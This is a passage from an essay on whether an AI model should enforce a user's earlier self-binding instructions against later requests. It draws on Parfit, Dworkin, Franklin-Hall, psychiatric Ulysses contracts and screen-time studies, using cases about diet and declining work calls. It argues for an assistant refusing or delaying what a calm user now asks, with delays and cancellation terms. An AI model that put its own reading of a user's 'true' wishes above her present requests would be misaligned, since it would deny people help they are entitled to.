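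With *resolute choice*, he doesn't need the app. He adopts the plan that is best by his preferences at 1:00 and follows it exactly. But a rule that people must always do this would make it irrational ever to act on new preferences. Someone who made a plan for her whole life at 20 would still have to follow it at 60. A milder rule would bind people only to plans they prefer at every moment the plans cover, but no such plan exists here because at 1:05 he would rather stay online.

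He could also treat his successive selves as a group that has to reach a compromise, for instance by averaging their utilities. Five minutes is the natural compromise, since it is the earlier self's first choice and the tempted self's second. But at 1:05 only the tempted self is there to carry it out, so he has to think of himself as part of the group just when he least wants to.

The last answer is that the wish for thirty minutes doesn't come from his *true self* and so doesn't count. People often talk about their own cravings this way, but it's hard to tell which wishes are the true ones. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, sort preferences into layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and commitments to abstract values. Alice's diet presumably belongs to a deeper layer than her craving. But a deeper commitment isn't always wiser. Someone might work through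 an illness out of pride, for example. An assistant that relied on this answer could also dismiss any inconvenient request as not really Alice's.

### Whether people keep the limits they set

Binding a later self works less well in practice than in theory. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes a dilemma for software that limits screen time. People often override a limit when it is easy to do so, but when they can't override it, many get frustrated and abandon the software.

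They tested a compromise with 46 people in the United States, who used three versions of a YouTube app for a week each. One opened on recommended videos, one opened on a search box, and the third let users switch between the two. People felt more in control and more satisfied when they could switch, and they found that their viewing matched their goals better. Alice's assistant could similarly show her healthy meals first and make her switch modes to see the rest. However, a week is too short to show whether people would keep an easily removed limit for months. *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) reports that users of behavior-change software weaken their regimen over time but expect to strengthen it again very soon.

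Wanting to be bound doesn't mean binding will work, either. *Appointments* (2021) offered men a financial commitment device to encourage them to get an HIV test. About half wanted one, but only 41 percent of those who signed up visited a clinic, and the rest lost their money. Among men who wanted the device, making an appointment was nearly twice as effective as using it. For Alice, an assistant that has dinner delivered before she gets hungry may do more good than one that argues with her at nine in the evening.

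### When the change lasts

Most people side with the one o'clock self in Pettigrew's example, but they are less inclined to side with the earlier self in his adoption example. In that example, a man who has close friends and spends his free time running an evening club for disabled adults doesn't want to become a parent. He knows that if he adopted a child, he would come to value parenthood more than the life he has now. Suppose he told his assistant never to help him adopt, whatever he said in the future. If he calmly asked for help five years later, a refusal would look like his earlier self oppressing him.

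The two cases differ in who has to live with the result. In the social media case, the temptation lasts half an hour, and at 1:31 the user is glad of the limit. If the would-be parent's values have changed for good, there may never be a later self who is glad the assistant refused. Later approval isn't enough by itself, since successful manipulation would also produce it. But the social media user approves of the limit both before and after the temptation, based on the same values.

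Derek Parfit devised a harder case in *Reasons and Persons*. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard him as no longer the man she made the promise to. In middle age he does lose them and asks her to revoke the document.

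The wife may feel that she can't be released, because only the young man could release her and he is gone. But if the older man is someone else, it is unclear why the younger man should decide what happens to the older man's property. If they are the same person, the younger man had a right to make the arrangement, but the older man would normally have the same right to cancel it. The nobleman's instruction works only if the two are close enough for the younger man to command the older, yet distinct enough that the older man can't release her.

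In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) treats the psychological connection between a person's earlier and later selves as a matter of degree, and argues that past commitments bind less when that connection is weak. This supports judging temptation and lasting change differently. Someone who logged on five minutes ago is connected to his earlier self in almost every way, so his commitment keeps nearly all its force. The nobleman's instruction has the least force after a deep change in his character, which is the situation he wrote it for.

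The peasants have a strong claim to the land whatever the nobleman owes his younger self, and much of the sympathy for his wife's refusal may come from that claim, whereas nobody else has a comparable stake in what Alice has for dinner.

### When the later self can't understand the earlier one

In these cases, the later self can still understand the earlier one's reasons, but dementia can take that ability away. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with advanced dementia. *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) reports that a medical student who visited her called her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks what her doctors should do if, before her illness, she had signed an instruction to give her only palliative treatment once she had dementia.

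Dworkin would follow Margo's instruction. He appeals to *precedent autonomy*, the idea that we can respect a person's self-government by carrying out a decision she made while she still could. He also distinguishes experiential interests, which concern how life feels, such as enjoying music, from critical interests, which concern whether what one values is realized. Critical interests can outlast the experience of caring about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sailor who wants his wooden boat preserved, which others can do for his sake even after he dies. On Dworkin's view, Margo's wish to avoid a life of dementia remains one of her most important interests, even though she no longer understands it.

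The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that a decision made today can affect only Margo's present and future. If Margo's earlier interests went unfulfilled, that is unfortunate, but nobody can fix it now. Dresser thinks that a patient's interests depend on her present capacities, and that it makes no sense to protect the dignity or privacy of someone who can no longer care about them. This view protects a patient who is happy now, but it also implies that a family has no reason, for the patient's own sake, to finish a project she devoted her life to and then forgot.

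Agnieszka Jaworska thinks Dworkin dismisses the later self too soon. Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines two abilities, holding values and acting on them, and Alzheimer's disease can destroy the second long before the first. A patient may be too confused to plan a visit but still value her family. Jaworska argues that as long as someone can value things, her present values should guide her care, and others should help her act on them.

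Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, takes a middle position. He asks whether a person is *answerable* for no longer holding a value, meaning that she can still understand why she held it and it makes sense to ask why she changed her mind. If she is, her present view replaces the old one, because taking her seriously as someone who makes judgments means letting her revise them. If illness has taken away her ability to understand the old value, she hasn't revised it, and it remains her last considered view.

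Franklin-Hall applies this test to one value at a time. Ms. Bell, who has dementia, happily gives family heirlooms to her neighbors, though keeping them in the family used to matter a great deal to her. On Jaworska's later view, which asks only whether a person can still care about anything, the old wish doesn't count while Ms. Bell cares about pleasing her neighbors. If three years later she can no longer care about anything, the old wish counts again. Franklin-Hall finds this hard to believe. He thinks the heirlooms and her present pleasure in giving them away can matter at the same time. To weigh them, he suggests imagining Ms. Bell as she was before her illness, seeing her present life and knowing she is about to live it. This favors the earlier perspective somewhat, but he argues that only the unimpaired person could consider both.

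His test is the most useful for an assistant because it explains how dementia differs from an ordinary change of mind. Dana can still say why she once wanted a firm, so her loss of interest is a revision even if it happened gradually. Alice can also explain what she wanted before, but she may not have revised anything. Franklin-Hall distinguishes what people value on calm reflection from what they merely desire, and Alice can crave a burger while valuing her health as much as ever.

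### Self-binding in psychiatry

Bipolar disorder comes in episodes, so patients often know from experience what they will want when they are ill and what they will think of it afterward. Some want to sign a *self-binding directive*, which asks doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse. People also call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens safely. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Pelc (2026) asks how the crew knew whether to trust the Ulysses who gave that order or the one who later asked to be untied.

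Since 2008, Dutch law has let a psychiatric patient write a directive that can bind her later, subject to procedural safeguards. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) describes these safeguards. An assessor must confirm that the patient is capable of making the decision when she writes the directive. She must specify the signs that should activate it, the treatment she wants, how long the treatment may last and when the directive expires. Before doctors can treat her against her will, a second psychiatrist must review the case and a judge must approve. To cancel the directive, she must meet the same conditions as for writing it.

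*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that very few patients complete a directive under the law and that doctors rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one. The Netherlands is one of very few places with such a law. Germany has no explicit provision for self-binding, according to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, although it makes advance refusals of treatment binding.

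German patients can cancel such a refusal without any formalities. Gloeckler and colleagues think this is sensible, because refusing treatment can be dangerous and canceling a refusal only lets the patient accept care. Dutch law makes a directive harder to cancel, because canceling it can leave a patient without the treatment she arranged. An assistant could likewise make an instruction easier to cancel when canceling it by mistake would do less harm. Alice would eat a burger if she canceled hers by mistake, while a gambler who canceled an instruction to block transfers to a casino may lose his savings.

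Patients view self-binding more favorably than the low use of directives suggests. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyzed a British survey of 932 people who said a professional had diagnosed them with the disorder. Of these, 77 percent said self-binding was a good idea and 10 percent said it was not. The researchers studied the reasons that 565 of them gave. Among those in favor, 89 percent mentioned that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill.

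Of the 65 who gave reasons against, 26 said that their thinking during an episode could still be valid. One enjoyed mania and found it productive. Others worried that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the directive. It would then be out of date, as an assistant's memory can be, but could still affect whether they were hospitalised.

The 77 percent probably overstates support. Only 5.6 percent of the people on a charity's mailing list completed the questionnaire, and they may have been unusually interested in planning their care. The question also began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea, which invites agreement. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier analysis of the same survey, found that interest in self-binding was associated with trust in mental health services. Users would also have reason to be careful about which AI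 assistant they let enforce their earlier choices. For example, an assistant that earns a commission on food deliveries could profit when a user broke the diet it was supposed to enforce.

The psychiatric case for overriding someone's wishes doesn't apply to Alice. Most of the respondents assumed that doctors would use a directive only once illness had impaired the patient's ability to decide. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* warns that such contracts may apply when the patient is probably still legally competent, as a hungry person certainly is. Alice's instruction can justify at most a short delay and a refusal to help. The assistant shouldn't lock her out of her bank account.

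### Testing Alice's instruction

An assistant has more reason to follow a person's earlier instruction if she foresaw the change in her values, if the change is brief or she disowns it, and if she can cancel the instruction after a delay. Foresight matters because she can't have decided a question she never considered. If the change is brief, she will hold the values behind the instruction for most of her later life. Being able to cancel keeps a mistake about the first two conditions from becoming permanent.

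Alice foresaw cravings when she gave the instruction. If she asks for fast food late at night and adds that she'll regret it, she is disowning the wish as she expresses it, and the assistant has good reason to refuse. It should remind her of her earlier instruction and offer something else. But if her doctor has told her the health problem is gone, the reason for the instruction is gone too, and the assistant should stop enforcing it immediately.

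Often the assistant can't tell whether the change is brief, and a delay helps it find out. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Alice's request to cancel reflects a lasting change. If it does, she will repeat the request the next morning with probability 0.95, and if it was only a craving, with probability 0.1. Once she has repeated it, the probability of a lasting change is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.95}{0.2\times0.95+0.8\times0.1}\approx 0.70$$

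The assistant should cancel the instruction at that point, even though there is still a 30 percent chance that her request came from a craving. Alice is calm, understands what she is giving up and has asked twice. If the assistant demanded more certainty, it would be judging how she should live. The delay leaves her without its help for one evening, but she can still order the burger herself.

Alice's original instruction covered any future request, including a request to cancel it. The best time to fix this is when she gives the instruction. The assistant could agree to refuse unhealthy orders, explain that she can cancel with a day's notice, and offer to ask her in three months whether she wants to continue. Like a Dutch directive, the instruction would then expire unless she renewed it. The assistant should store the exact wording, the reason and the date, because an instruction that fades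 like ordinary evidence would lose its force even if Alice still wanted it followed.

### Testing Dana's instructions

Suppose Dana has come to prefer free evenings and tells her assistant to decline late calls for the next six months, even if she later asks it to accept one. She can cancel the instruction with a day's notice.

| What happens | Did she foresee it? | Is the change brief or disowned? | What the assistant should do |
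|---|---|---|---|
| A client offers double the fee an hour before dinner, and she says to accept | Yes | Probably | Decline, and remind her why |
| A client has an emergency that only she can deal with | No | Her values haven't changed | Put the call through if she agrees |
| She takes out a large loan and asks on a quiet Sunday to resume late calls | No | No | Resume them at once |
| After four months she says she misses the work | Perhaps | No sign of it | Cancel if she confirms the next day |

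The first case is less clear than it looks, because after a day the chance to take the call is gone and a delay amounts to a refusal. If losing the client would hurt her badly, the assistant should at least tell her that the offer exists and that she can call back herself. If it hid the offer, it would be deciding for her with information she didn't have.

Suppose Dana had given the opposite instruction a year earlier, when she still put work first. She told the assistant that if she ever started to prefer free evenings, it should treat this as laziness and keep booking late calls whatever she said. She correctly foresaw the change, but it has lasted, she endorses it on reflection, and she left herself no way to cancel the instruction. Like the nobleman, she was trying to bind a later self who would have good reasons to disagree. The assistant should have declined to accept the instruction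 on those terms and offered to remind her once of why work had mattered. If it did accept, it should stop booking the calls when she confirms that she wants her evenings free.
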